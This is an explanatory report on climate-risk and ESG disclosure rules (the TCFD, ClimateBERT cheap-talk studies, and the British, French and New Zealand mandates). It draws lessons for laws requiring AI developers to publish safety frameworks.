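# What climate-risk and ESG disclosure rules show about laws requiring AI developers to publish safety frameworks

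## How a duty to publish is supposed to change what a company does

A disclosure mandate is a law that requires a company to publish information about its conduct but does not itself regulate that conduct. Such a law might require a manufacturer to publish how much carbon dioxide it emitted last year. The manufacturer would break the law by omitting or falsifying the figure, but not by emitting twice as much next year. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) recounts how the United States Congress required accurate ingredient labels on food in 1906 and, after the stock market crash of 1929, required companies that sold shares to the public to reveal their earnings and liabilities. Climate-risk rules, and the broader set of environmental, social and governance (ESG) rules, extend the practice to pollution, working conditions and the way directors run a company.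 Several laws now also require developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe.

Legislators have more direct tools than disclosure. They can give companies a clear signal by setting a standard, such as a limit on emissions, or by putting a price on the harm through a tax or a market in permits. Under a disclosure mandate, the pressure has to come from the people who read the information, and the company decides whether and how to respond. That looseness is a good part of the political appeal. People who disagree about how far a factory must cut its emissions can often agree that its neighbours should know what it emits. *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2019), a review of economic research on corporate social responsibility (CSR), suggests that reporting mandates may be popular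 partly because they look less intrusive than ordinary regulation. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes governments turning to compulsory disclosure when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. According to The American Prospect, the same three scholars counted 133 such policies that the US federal government adopted between 1996 and 2005.

*Mandatory Corporate Climate Disclosures* (Armour, Enriques and Wetzer, 2021) calls a direct price on emissions the best solution but notes that policymakers consider it politically infeasible. When the paper was written, the world's average carbon price was about $3 a tonne, while studies suggested that at least $40 to $80 was necessary. The paper describes helping investors to price climate risk for themselves as the second-best strategy.

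A safety framework is a document an AI developer publishes on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its most capable models. It covers which dangerous abilities the developer tests for, what the developer will do if it finds them, and who decides. When Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* at the request of the state's governor, legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills that would require developers to publish protocols for the most severe risks and undergo annual outside audits. A safety framework resembles a company's climate-risk report, which is usually modeled on the 2017 recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). Both describe governance and risk management, and in both cases the harm falls largely on outsiders. Most people whose homes flood or who are injured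 by a misused model are not the company's customers or shareholders, and much of their loss never appears in its accounts. Economists call such a harm an externality.

A narrative disclosure describes a company's governance, strategy or risk management, while a metric disclosure reports a quantity that the company measures by a fixed method. For climate, the usual metric is tonnes of carbon dioxide, which companies sort into three scopes. A carmaker's Scope 1 emissions come from its own sources, such as the gas it burns in the paint shop. Scope 2 covers the energy it buys, chiefly electricity. Scope 3 covers its suppliers and customers, including the steelworks and all the petrol that drivers burn in its cars. The carmaker can calculate Scope 1 from its fuel bills, but it has to estimate Scope 3, largely from other people's records.

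### When transparency works

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies and concluded that such policies are often ineffective or counterproductive. Its explanation rests on a cycle described in their 2004 paper. The law makes a company release new information, users notice it and act differently, and the company notices the change and responds. If any step fails, the process stops.

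Fung and colleagues conclude that disclosure works only if users routinely consider the information when they make decisions and managers routinely consider how users respond. Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County meet both conditions. Since 1997 restaurants there have had to display a grade of A, B or C in the window, where diners can see it when choosing where to eat. Restaurants with high grades gained revenue and those with a C lost it, hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. Hospital report cards mostly fail to meet these conditions. Surveys suggest that most patients ignore them and keep relying on their doctors, family and friends.

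They also distinguish having effects from being effective. If shoppers read a new label and pick a biscuit that is low in calories but high in saturated fat, the label has changed their behaviour without reducing heart disease. American manufacturers who had to publish their toxic releases did cut them overall, but some may have replaced a listed chemical with a more toxic unlisted one, and others only changed their estimating techniques, which improved the reported figures but not the releases themselves. Real effects are changes in what companies do, rather than in what they report, and a fall in a reported figure can reflect either.

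*Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, the book's final chapter, lists six features that make a problem suitable for disclosure. A lack of information must contribute substantially to the harm. People must agree on how to measure improvement, and communicating the result must be practical. Readers need the will and the means to choose differently, and companies must be able to do better. Finally, uneven results must be tolerable. On this last point, the chapter contrasts disclosure with the American ban on leaded petrol. Labels at the pump would have left some communities exposed to more lead than others, and lead damages children's brains.

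The chapter also argues that disclosure is poorly suited to greenhouse gases. Global warming fundamentally comes from the overuse of a shared resource rather than from a lack of information, so tradable permits suit it better. Disclosure suits local pollution well, because residents lack facts that the factory has. Under this theory, climate reporting is a hard case for disclosure, so weak results there would not show that disclosure fails everywhere.

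The same chapter shows how industry opposition can block a disclosure rule. After the US Institute of Medicine reported that medical errors killed at least 44,000 Americans a year, it recommended that hospitals disclose the errors that caused death or serious injury. Doctors' and hospitals' associations formed a coalition against the idea, and a bill to require disclosure never left committee. Everyone involved had recognised how much power the information would give patients. When a mandate passes easily, it may be because companies expect it to burden them little.

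### Five routes from publication to conduct

A duty to publish may change what a company does in five ways. Investors may value the company differently, customers and campaigners may put pressure on it, its managers may learn from measuring, others may compare it with its rivals, and it can now face legal penalties for false statements. Each of these depends on something that the duty to publish does not provide by itself.

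Most climate disclosure rules are meant to work through investors. If a report reveals that a company has more to lose from floods, or from a future carbon tax, than the market had assumed, investors pay less for its shares and lenders charge it more. Managers weigh the return on each new project against the cost of capital, so some projects are no longer worth doing. This works only if the harm a company does hurts its own finances, or if its investors care about the harm for other reasons. Armour and colleagues acknowledge that a small number of firms produce a large share of emissions, and that those emissions do not reduce the firms' profits until somebody taxes them. They see some hope in index funds, which hold shares across the market and can lose money on one company because of the damage another does, and in ESG funds, whose clients may accept a lower return. But if better reporting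 makes capital cheaper, as its advocates hope, Christensen and colleagues expect the company to invest more in general, including in dirty projects.

A reporting rule's definition of materiality, the test of what a company must report, determines how much of this problem the rule addresses. Financial materiality covers effects on the company that a reasonable investor would want to know about. Double materiality adds the company's effects on the world, so it includes untaxed carbon dioxide emissions that a rule based on financial materiality can leave out. In practice, the two categories overlap because a company's effects on the world can also affect its finances. Plastic packaging is a trivial cost to most firms, but it matters to investors once consumers threaten a boycott over it.

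Even when a company's investors are content, customers and campaigners can press it to change by refusing to buy, shaming it in the press or lobbying for stricter law. To do so, they must be able to understand the information and have some real choice. American employers had to label hazardous substances at work, but the labels had little impact, in part because workers could seldom change either their job or their workplace. Intermediaries can make information easier to understand. Environmental groups, for example, turned raw data on toxic releases into rankings of factories that residents could search by postal code. But Christensen and colleagues doubt that consumers can judge the relative harm of different pollutants. They compare the problem to aviation, where governments could have made airlines publish safety data and left passengers to decide. They think disclosure in such a complex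 field is unlikely to be an effective substitute for a regulator with wide powers.

Some companies act before anyone outside has reacted. A company has to measure something before it can publish the figure, and managers who had never added up their fuel use may find waste worth cutting. Chemical manufacturers promised drastic reductions in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures. Fung and colleagues interpret this as managers anticipating the public's response. But the measurements alone could also have prompted the promises, so the episode does not show how much managers learn from measuring. Managers learn only when the duty makes them measure something new and they can act on the result. A company that writes down the procedures it already follows learns little. Some companies cannot find out what they are required to report. US law requires companies to report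 whether their products contain minerals that may finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo. Christensen and colleagues cite a study by Kim and Davis (2016) of more than 1,300 companies under that rule. It found that 80% could not say whether their products were free of such minerals, and only 1% could state with certainty that they were.

Christensen and colleagues expect comparison with rivals, along with pressure from outsiders, to be among the strongest ways that disclosure changes companies. A manager who learns that a competitor makes the same steel with a third less energy has a target and knows it can be reached. Companies near the bottom of a ranking also fear the publicity. These effects depend on companies reporting the same quantity, measured by the same method, with the same rules for which operations to include. A reader can hardly rank two companies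 whose reports each describe a "robust" process in their own words. But common metrics also cause problems, because they reward companies for what is measured and not for what is left out. Weil and colleagues give the example of hospitals that must publish only some aspects of patient safety, which may let the unreported risks grow or discourage high-risk patients from coming.

A duty to publish also exposes a company to action by regulators, or lawsuits by its shareholders, if it describes its conduct falsely. This is how the law addresses greenwashing, meaning statements that make a company's environmental conduct look better than it is. It works only if the statements are precise enough to be false and some authority is able and willing to check them. Companies can meet a narrative reporting duty with boilerplate, meaning generic text without details or figures, and Christensen and colleagues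 expect a mandate to produce more of it. The threat of punishment may even make reports vaguer, because a statement that commits the company to nothing is easier to defend.

Two studies in the review suggest that omissions are a bigger problem in company disclosures than false statements. Boiral (2013) found that sustainability reports from a small set of energy and mining firms did not properly discuss 90% of significant negative events, such as major spills. Peters and Romi (2013) found 72% non-compliance with a US rule requiring companies to disclose environmental penalties, even though the rule set an explicit threshold.

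The usual remedy is assurance, an outside party's check of a published report. In limited assurance, the checker makes enquiries and states that it found nothing to suggest a serious error. Reasonable assurance is a deeper check, much like a financial audit, and ends with an opinion that the report is correct in all important respects. A checker can trace an emissions figure back to fuel invoices, but has no similar records for testing a claim that the board takes climate risk seriously. Given the accounting scandals, Christensen and colleagues do not expect voluntary private checks to be enough without public enforcement. They add that the agencies that oversee financial reporting may not have the scientific knowledge to police such reports.

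### Estimating the effect

Emissions rise and fall for many reasons, so a drop after a new law proves little. Most studies of climate mandates use a design called difference-in-differences. The researcher takes companies that the law covers (the treated group) and similar companies that it does not, and compares how each group changed. Suppose the treated companies emitted 100 tonnes each before the law and 88 after it, while the untreated went from 100 to 95. The untreated group's fall of 5 tonnes stands for what would have happened anyway, through mild winters or cheaper solar power. What remains is the estimated effect of the law:

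(88 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −12 + 5 = −7 tonnes.

The weak point is the assumption that both groups would have moved in parallel without the law, when they may already have been diverging. Mandates tend to cover the largest companies, which often had climate programmes before they were required to report. If the treated group had also fallen by 12 tonnes the year before, from 112 to 100, and the untreated group by 5, from 105 to 100, then the 7-tonne gap predates the law, and the law may have had no effect. Careful researchers therefore plot several earlier years and check whether the lines are parallel. Even parallel lines cannot rule out another event that affected only the large companies in the year the law took effect, such as a new carbon price.

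How companies respond to the law can also distort the estimate. Companies that cut emissions before it takes effect, because they expect it, lower their own starting point, which makes the estimated effect too small. Christensen and colleagues warn that harmful operations may also shift from listed companies, which must report, to private ones, which need not. That would make the estimated effect too large. Suppose a listed company and a private one each emit 100 tonnes, and the listed company sells the private one a plant that emits 5 tonnes. The listed company now emits 95 tonnes and the private one 105, so the estimated reduction is 10 tonnes, although total emissions have not changed.

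## The TCFD recommendations as a voluntary standard

The model for most climate-risk reports began as a voluntary standard. It came from financial regulators, who worried about the stability of banks and insurers. According to a briefing by the California State Treasurer (2023), the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 group of large economies asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to review how the financial sector could take account of climate change. The FSB is an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators that monitors threats to the financial system. Mark Carney, who chaired it in 2015 while governor of the Bank of England, has warned that investors might suddenly recognise climate risks they had ignored, as Armour and colleagues recount. Many assets would then lose value at once, which could threaten major financial institutions.

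The FSB set up the TCFD in December 2015, with 32 members from business and Michael Bloomberg, the founder of a financial data company, as chair. Companies could already choose among nearly 400 schemes for reporting on climate or sustainability. The task force wanted a single set of recommendations, written for investors, lenders and insurers, that companies would follow in their annual financial filings. It published them as *Recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures* (2017).

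### Eleven disclosures under four headings

| Heading | What a company should disclose |
|---|---|
| Governance | How the board oversees climate risks and opportunities; what role management plays in assessing and managing them |
| Strategy | The risks and opportunities it has identified over the short, medium and long term; their impact on its business, strategy and financial planning; how well its strategy would hold up in different climate scenarios, including one with warming of 2°C or less |
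| Risk management | How it identifies and assesses climate risks; how it manages them; how this work fits into its overall risk management |
| Metrics and targets | The metrics it uses; its Scope 1, Scope 2 and, if appropriate, Scope 3 emissions; its targets and its performance against them |

Most of these disclosures are narrative. The task force asked for the strategy and metrics disclosures only where the information was material, but it asked for the governance and risk management disclosures regardless. A company that judged climate change unimportant to its finances could therefore describe its committees and procedures, leave out its strategy and metrics, and still follow the recommendations.

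The most demanding item is the last one under strategy, scenario analysis, in which a company imagines several futures and works out how its business would fare in each. One scenario might test its transition risks, which come from society's response to climate change, such as a new tax or a cheaper clean technology. Another might test its physical risks, such as floods and droughts. Suppose a cement maker emits 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and earns a profit of €300 million. In a scenario where governments tax carbon dioxide at €50 a tonne, it would owe €250 million, which would take most of its profit unless it could raise its prices or change its kilns to emit less. In a scenario with little climate policy and more warming, it would owe no carbon tax but might lose a quarry to flooding.

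Companies use scenarios because nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities of climate risks. Armour and colleagues point out that these risks play out over decades, that past data are a poor guide to them, and that they depend on one another. For instance, if governments act quickly, transition risks rise and physical risks fall.

### What companies reported and what they left out

More than 100 organisations declared their support for the recommendations in 2017. By 2023 over 4,850 had done so, including companies, governments and civil society groups. But declaring support did not require a company to make any of the eleven disclosures.

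To measure reporting itself, the task force used AI software to search more than 19,000 reports from 1,365 large companies, whether or not they were supporters, for TCFD's *2023 Status Report* (2023). The average company made 3.2 of the eleven recommended disclosures in financial year 2020 and 5.3 in 2022. The share making at least five rose from 18% to 58%, but only 4% made all eleven in 2022.

Companies most often reported the metrics they used (71% in 2022), followed by their emissions and their targets (66% each). Disclosure grew fastest for climate risks and opportunities, up 26 percentage points in two years, and for the board's oversight, up 25. Only 11% disclosed how their strategy would hold up under different scenarios, the least common disclosure in all three years. The cement maker would have to discuss its €250 million tax bill in this disclosure.

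*CHATREPORT* (2023) describes a tool that uses a language model to score company reports against the eleven TCFD disclosures. In the tool's assessment, for example, Shell's 2022 report acknowledged climate risks but gave too little detail on how the company's strategy would adapt under different scenarios, and did not address how the strategy would withstand physical risks.

The task force had wanted companies to put this information in their financial filings, but on average, each disclosure was four times more likely to appear in a sustainability or annual report.

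These figures show that reporting spread, but the task force said its software checked only whether a report contained matching information, not how good that information was. The voluntary standard also does not account for all of the growth, because several governments were making such reports compulsory in the same years. Britain's financial regulator, for instance, had told many listed companies to follow the recommendations or explain why they had not.

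### Did supporters report more?

Bingler, Kraus and Leippold (2022), in *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, tested whether companies that supported the recommendations went on to disclose more. They built ClimateBERT, a version of the language model BERT adapted to climate text, to identify climate-risk information and sort it under the four TCFD headings. According to a summary for investors by Bingler and colleagues, they trained it on more than 17,000 hand-labelled sentences about climate risk and more than 300,000 ordinary sentences from annual reports. They then applied it to the annual reports of more than 800 TCFD supporters over six years, starting before the recommendations existed.

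Between 2017 and 2020, the share of these reports that dealt with TCFD topics rose by only about 1.9 percentage points, mostly under governance and risk management. Outside energy and utilities, companies wrote particularly little about strategy or metrics and targets, which investors need to judge a company's exposure. The researchers suspected that many supporters had only rearranged existing information under the new headings. They concluded that TCFD support was "mostly cheap talk" and that companies cherry-picked the topics that required them to reveal the least.

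ClimateBERT's result on metrics seems to conflict with the task force's finding that metrics were the most common disclosure. But the task force checked whether a disclosure appeared anywhere in a company's reports, while ClimateBERT measured how much of the annual report was about it. A company that prints its emissions in one line counts as disclosing them under the first method but adds almost nothing to the total under the second. ClimateBERT may therefore understate disclosures that consist of a few numbers. That does not explain why it found little text on strategy, which takes paragraphs to describe, and the task force also found little disclosure on strategy.

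### The cheap-talk index

In this reference, cheap talk means commitments stated too imprecisely for anyone to tell whether they were kept. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, measured it directly. They ran ClimateBERT on 14,584 annual reports, covering 2010 to 2020, from about 1,500 companies in the MSCI World index, which tracks large listed companies in developed countries. The model picked out climate commitments and classified each as specific, meaning that it contained something numerical or quantifiable, or non-specific. The index is a simple ratio:

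cheap-talk index = non-specific climate commitments ÷ all climate commitments.

Suppose an airline's annual report contains 20 climate commitments. Eight are specific, such as "we will cut emissions per passenger by 30% by 2030", and twelve are vague, such as "we are committed to a greener future for aviation". Its index, the share of commitments that are vague, is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60. The next year it adds two specific commitments and ten vague ones, so its index rises to 22 ÷ 32, or about 0.69. The report now has ten specific commitments, up from eight, but a reader has to find them among 22 vague ones.

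The index measures only precision, so a promise to cut emissions by 1% by 2050 counts as specific, as does an ambitious target that the company later drops. It also covers only annual reports. If the airline publishes detailed targets in its sustainability report but only a general statement in its annual report, it will score badly. The researchers chose annual reports because they are legally binding, which gives companies a stronger reason to be accurate, and because investors expect to find financially relevant information there.

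In a summary of the study, Bingler and colleagues report that climate commitments increased by nearly 20% between 2010 and 2020, while cheap talk increased by almost 80%. The second figure is a relative increase, such as a rise in an index from 0.30 to 0.54. Banks, insurers and other financial companies increased their commitments by more than 150% and their cheap talk by more than 60%.

*Discourse vs emissions* (2025), a newer study that also used language models, had more favorable results. It found that 77.6% of the US-listed companies it examined made specific climate commitments, while 22.4% stayed vague or generic. This does not show that companies have improved since 2020, because the two studies cover different companies and use different measures. A company can make a specific commitment and still have a high cheap-talk index.

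### Voluntary support and investor pressure

The 2024 study also compared three initiatives that might make companies more precise. By publicly supporting the TCFD, a company signals that it takes climate risk seriously. Under the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), an outside body checks a company's emissions target. In Climate Action 100+, large investors choose companies and press them directly on climate change.

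In slides on the study, Bingler and colleagues compare companies in the initiatives with others in the same country, sector and year. On the index, which runs from 0 to 100, TCFD supporters scored about 3.5 points higher than non-supporters, meaning that more of their commitments were vague. Companies under pressure from Climate Action 100+ scored about 6 points lower, or 3.6 points lower once the researchers adjusted for financial differences. Having a science-based target made no clear difference. For 2017 to 2020 alone, the gap for TCFD supporters shrank to about 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance, while the Climate Action 100+ result persisted.

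TCFD supporters may have differed from other companies before they declared support. A company that feels exposed to criticism might both write vaguely about the climate and sign up to a popular initiative. If a supermarket chain scored 60 both before and after declaring support, while similar chains scored 55, the study's method would show a 5-point gap between supporters and non-supporters even though declaring support changed nothing. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each company with its own earlier reports, but the models in the slides adjust for country, sector and year, not for the individual company. The 2022 study followed supporters over time but had no comparison group of non-supporters.

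The same objection applies to the good result for investor pressure. Climate Action 100+ concentrates on heavy emitters, and *Discourse vs emissions* found that companies with higher emissions were more likely to make specific commitments anyway, so the investors may have picked companies that were already precise. In their summary for investors, Bingler and colleagues wrote that supporting the TCFD "led to" more cheap talk, but the abstract of the published paper claims only an association, which is all this method can show. The association is still a problem for the voluntary standard, because supporters should have scored lower on cheap talk than other companies if declaring support had reliably signalled precise reporting.

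### Cheap talk, emissions and bad news

Vague commitments would matter less if the companies that made them were cutting emissions anyway. Bingler and colleagues compared each company's index with the change in its emissions in the same year. They found no link over the whole decade, but from 2017 to 2020, companies with a higher index increased their total emissions faster. For Scope 1 and 2 emissions, which companies control most directly, the link was significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. The total also includes Scope 3 emissions, and some of the emissions data are estimates, so changes in the estimates could explain part of the result. The evidence supports treating a high index as a warning sign about a company's emissions, but it does not show that the vagueness of a company's commitments affected its emissions.

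The researchers also looked at negative environmental news, weighting each incident by its severity, its novelty and how widely the press covered it. Companies with more bad news had more cheap talk in the same year, which is consistent with an attempt to repair their reputations. Companies with more cheap talk also had somewhat more bad news the following year, possibly because vague commitments are a symptom of poor management, which leads to further incidents. Both patterns were stronger after 2017.

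### What investors still could not price

Armour and colleagues argue that even a company that follows the voluntary standard may not tell investors enough to price its climate risk. To estimate flood losses, an investor needs to know where the company's factories are and what they depend on. Satellites can supply some of this, but estimating transition losses requires information that only the company can reveal, such as the future oil price it assumes when it decides whether to drill a new field. In 2018 the investment firm Sarasin & Partners suggested that European oil and gas companies might be overstating their profits and capital because they assumed prices that did not fit with governments' promises to phase out fossil fuels. An investor could not check those assumptions by reading how often a company's board discusses climate change.

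Emissions figures only partly help investors, because they describe the past and don't measure a company's physical risk. A warehouse on a flood plain, for example, may emit very little. In 2019, three quarters of the people who used climate disclosures wanted more information on the financial impact of climate risks. In 2022, the task force surveyed asset managers and asset owners, such as pension funds, and both groups said their main difficulty was insufficient information from the companies they invested in. Nearly all the respondents had adopted the recommendations or planned to, so they wanted the standard to succeed.

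Economists have a standard argument, called unravelling, for expecting companies to volunteer such information anyway. Suppose investors know that three companies face climate losses of £10 million, £50 million and £90 million, but not which company faces which loss. They take the average, £50 million, off the value of each. The safest company then discloses its loss, because doing so raises its value by £40 million. The average loss for the two silent companies is now £70 million, so the middle company gains £20 million by disclosing too. Investors can then work out that the last company faces a £90 million loss, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

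According to Armour and colleagues, this may never start with climate risk. Disclosure costs money and can reveal a company's supply chain or plans to competitors. If those costs exceed £40 million for the safest company, it will stay silent, and the other two can then stay silent without being identified as riskier. Investors cannot tell whether a silent company has something to hide or only finds disclosure too costly, so they keep applying the average. The riskiest company then raises money more cheaply than it should.

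The information that one company publishes also helps investors value its rivals, because analysts price companies by comparing them. The company bears the cost of disclosing but receives only part of the benefit, so each would prefer the others to go first. Managers may also hold back because an honest report will lower the share price if the market is underestimating the company's climate risk. Armour and colleagues conclude that governments should make climate disclosure compulsory.

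### A common format

In his letter introducing the final status report, Bloomberg called the task force's work "an unequivocal success", mainly because its format had spread. Several older reporting schemes had aligned with the TCFD by 2019. By 2023, 19 jurisdictions producing close to 60% of the world's economic output had adopted or proposed reporting requirements based on the recommendations. The common format matters because investors had complained that they could not compare companies that reported under different schemes. The FSB would also have struggled to impose a format from the start, when few companies had tried to report this way.

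Defenders of the standard can also argue that it built expertise. The task force published guidance on scenario analysis and risk management and held workshops for companies. Armour and colleagues, despite their criticism, see climate disclosure as a way for companies and investors to learn. On this view, a poor first report is still useful if it leads to a better one, because it lets investors ask better questions, and the answers show what information is missing.

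There is stronger evidence that the recommendations created a common format than that they built expertise. Governments verifiably copied the four headings. If companies had learned a great deal, it should show in their scenario analysis, which takes the most skill. Yet five years after the recommendations came out, only about one company in nine disclosed how its strategy would fare under different scenarios. Bloomberg conceded in his letter that companies were slow to report the effects of climate change on their business and financial planning.

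The TCFD disbanded on 12 October 2023, when it published that report. The FSB passed the job of monitoring company reports to the IFRS Foundation, which oversees the accounting rules that listed companies use in much of the world. In June of that year, the foundation's International Sustainability Standards Board had issued climate reporting standards based on the TCFD recommendations. FSB (2023) reported that all of its member jurisdictions had introduced, or taken steps to introduce, requirements, guidance or expectations on climate disclosure.

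The ClimateBERT researchers became more doubtful that making TCFD reports compulsory would be enough. After their first study, they suggested it might stop the cherry-picking, and pointed to France, where large financial institutions already had to report and disclosures on strategy and metrics were much fuller. After their second, they wrote that even compulsory reports would not be accurate enough for investors to rely on without further rules, standardisation and guidance.

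## Compulsory narrative reports in Britain, France and New Zealand

France, Britain and New Zealand have each required large companies or investors to publish climate reports much like those the TCFD recommended. A legal duty can stop a company from declaring support for a standard and then publishing almost nothing, but it may do less to prevent vague reports.

### Britain's listing rule and company law

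The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates Britain's financial markets, began with its listing rules, the conditions companies accept when they list shares in London. For financial years from January 2021, companies in the strictest listing category had to state in their annual reports whether they had made the disclosures the TCFD recommended. The FCA extended the rule to a wider group of listed companies a year later.

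The rule is known as "comply or explain". A company that leaves out a disclosure must say which one, why, and what it is doing to be able to make it in future. A clothing retailer could satisfy the rule by saying that it has not tested its strategy against different climate scenarios because it lacks data on its cotton suppliers, and that it expects to run the tests in two years. This approach spares companies from inventing figures while they are still learning, and it gives investors a list of what is missing. But the retailer can postpone the work again two years later.

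The government then added a reporting duty in company law, for financial years starting in or after April 2022. It covers listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees, and private companies of that size with a turnover above £500 million. Including large private companies makes it harder for a listed company to take a polluting plant out of public reporting by selling it.

Under this duty, companies must describe their governance, their procedures and their main climate risks. Directors may leave out the effect on the business model, its resilience in different scenarios, the targets and the indicators used to track them, but only if they reasonably believe that readers don't need the information to understand the business, and they must explain why. British law thus kept the imbalance in the TCFD's design, since companies must always describe their governance but can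 sometimes omit their scenario analysis.

The regulators' reviews found weaknesses similar to those in the studies of voluntary reports. When the FCA reviewed the first reports under its rule in 2022, most companies claimed to have followed most of the recommendations, though less often for scenario analysis and metrics than for governance and risk management. Some claimed to have made a disclosure when they had written very little. The Financial Reporting Council, which oversees company reporting and audit, reviewed a sample of reports the same year. It asked companies for more specific information, a better balance between risks and opportunities, and a clearer link to their financial statements. Without that link, a cement maker might call a carbon tax a serious threat in its climate report but assume in its accounts that its kilns will keep earning money for thirty years.

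The requirements therefore got more companies to report and gave the regulators grounds to ask for better reports. But the reviews examined only what companies wrote, so they offer no evidence that the companies changed their conduct.

### France's Article 173

The best evidence on conduct comes from France, where the duty fell on investors rather than on the companies that emit. Article 173 of the energy transition law of August 2015 took effect in January 2016, before the TCFD had published its recommendations. It applies to institutional investors (insurers, pension funds and asset managers) but not to banks. These investors must report their investments' emissions, their exposure to physical and transition risks, and how consistent their portfolios are with limiting warming to 2°C. Like the British listing rule, the law lets investors omit information if they explain why. It also lets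 them choose their own methods, because legislators hoped that competition would produce better ones.

The reports were often poor. *Showing off cleaner hands*, a working paper by the Banque de France economists Mésonnier and Nguyen (2021), describes an official review in which only half of the 48 largest institutions published at least some information on every required subject. Mésonnier and Nguyen examined what the investors did with their money, not the quality of the reports.

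They listed the shares and bonds of fossil-fuel companies worldwide and matched them with central bank records of who held each one, quarter by quarter, from the end of 2013 to September 2019. The matched data covered 2,157 companies. Because the law exempted banks and applied only in France, the economists could use a triple difference, which adds another comparison to the difference-in-differences method. Suppose fossil-fuel holdings start at 100 in every group. They fall to 75 among French institutional investors and rise to 110 among French banks. In the rest of the euro area, they rise to 120 among institutional investors and 115 among banks. The estimate is then:

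(−25 − 10) − (20 − 15) = −35 − 5 = −40.

The comparison with French banks controls for anything that affected the whole French financial sector, such as the publicity around the Paris climate summit of December 2015. The comparison with other countries controls for anything that affected institutional investors across the euro area.

The study estimated an effect of −0.496 on the logarithm of each holding's value. Since 1 − e^(−0.496) ≈ 0.39, French institutional investors held about 39% less in fossil-fuel securities than they would have held without the law. They had about €71 billion in these securities at the end of 2015, and 39% of that is roughly €28 billion. This is the difference between what they held and an estimate of what they would have held, so it partly reflects growth in the holdings of the investors used for comparison.

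The result held up in several checks. The groups had moved in parallel before 2016, and the gap was still there in 2019. The gap barely changed when the economists held prices constant, which shows that the investors sold securities or did not replace bonds that matured, rather than just holding securities that lost value. The result also did not depend on any one large country in the comparison group.

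The records group all French asset managers together, and likewise insurers and pension funds, so a few very large firms could account for much of the change. Also, no comparison can rule out an influence that reached only French institutional investors in those years, such as a campaign aimed at them. Even so, this is much stronger evidence of changed conduct than a count of words in annual reports.

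The pattern of sales suggests that the investors cared about how their portfolios would look. The effect was about twice as large for coal and unconventional fuels, such as oil sands and shale gas, as for conventional oil and gas. Campaigners had singled out many of the investments in coal and unconventional fuels, and a plan to leave coal is easy to explain to the public. Investors also cut their holdings of companies outside the euro area 3.5 times as much as those of companies inside it, although the location of a company's headquarters does not change how its emissions affect the climate.

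Mésonnier and Nguyen conclude that even loosely defined reporting standards may be enough to change investment decisions. That is a fair reading of their result, but it does not easily extend to purely narrative reports. Article 173 called for figures on a portfolio's emissions and its share in high-emitting industries. An investor can improve both figures within days by selling shares, while a cement maker has to rebuild its kilns to cut its emissions.

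France tightened the rules in 2021 with a decree that set out what regulators expected. Hubert (2021), in *New climate-related disclosure requirements for French investors*, welcomed the decree's attempt to improve reports but regretted that it did not encourage investors to clarify their own role in fighting climate change.

### Does selling a holding cut emissions?

The French study measures investors' holdings, not the emissions of the companies they sold. When a fund sells shares in an oil company, another investor buys them, and the company doesn't lose money or close any wells. The sale can affect emissions only by raising the company's cost of capital, which happens only if enough investors refuse to hold its securities.

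Several of the study's figures suggest that this effect was small. The fossil-fuel securities in the data were worth about €4,900 billion in September 2019, and €28 billion is about 0.6% of that. Other investors could buy that much without changing prices much. The French investors also mainly reduced their holdings of shares rather than bonds. Companies have to repay bonds, but not shares, and often issue new bonds to do so, which gives lenders a regular chance to refuse. The response was strongest for coal and unconventional fuels, but all euro area financial institutions together held only about €10 billion in companies specialising in these.

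A shareholder who sells also gives up its vote. If the buyer cares less about the climate, the company may face less pressure. But sales by well-known investors might embarrass a company or encourage politicians to regulate it, and a study of portfolios would miss both effects. The French law affected investors, but whether it reduced emissions is unknown.

### New Zealand's shrinking regime

New Zealand passed its law in 2021 and calls itself the first country with compulsory climate reports based on a set standard. The first reports appeared in 2024, under the TCFD's four headings. The law covered large banks, insurers and fund managers, as well as listed companies worth more than NZ$60 million. The *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2026) from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) explains how the law was meant to work. Listed companies would describe their climate risks,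 banks and insurers would use the descriptions when they lent or wrote policies, fund managers would use them to choose investments, and savers could then choose between funds. Officials also hoped that companies would rethink their plans as they wrote the reports.

In October 2025, after only a small number of reporting rounds, the cabinet decided to narrow the regime. According to MBIE's *Mandatory climate-related disclosures*, the changes would raise the threshold for listed companies to NZ$1 billion and remove fund managers altogether. They would also end the rule that treats directors as liable when their company breaches its reporting duties. In 2026 the government decided to release health and life insurers too. The officials' count of reporting organisations shows how much each step removes:

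| | Original regime | After the 2025 decision | After insurers leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies | 100 | 34 | 34 |
| Fund managers | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Insurers | 17 | 17 | 8 |
| Banks and building societies | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 164 | 76 | 67 |

The case for the 2025 cuts was that reports cost more than they were worth. A listed company worth NZ$60 million is small, and few investors may read its scenario analysis. The government also believed that the liability rules added to costs and discouraged full disclosure. But without reports from fund managers, savers lose the final step in the flow of information that the law was meant to create.

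The officials advised against removing the insurers. They estimated that reporting cost each insurer between NZ$261,500 and NZ$600,000 a year, and found no evidence that this outweighed the benefits. They also acknowledged that there was "no firm evidence" on whether the regime was achieving its aims. The minister went ahead with the removal anyway. A disclosure mandate is easy to cut back when companies know their costs but nobody can yet measure the benefits.

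The Financial Markets Authority (FMA), which enforces the regime, let some companies stop reporting before Parliament had acted. It granted "no action" relief to organisations that were due to leave the regime, meaning it would not pursue them for not reporting. In June 2026, FMA (2026) reminded the insurers that the law on fair dealing would still apply to anything they published voluntarily. New Zealand Parliament's *Financial Markets Conduct Amendment Bill* (2026), which contains the changes, was still before the full House in August.

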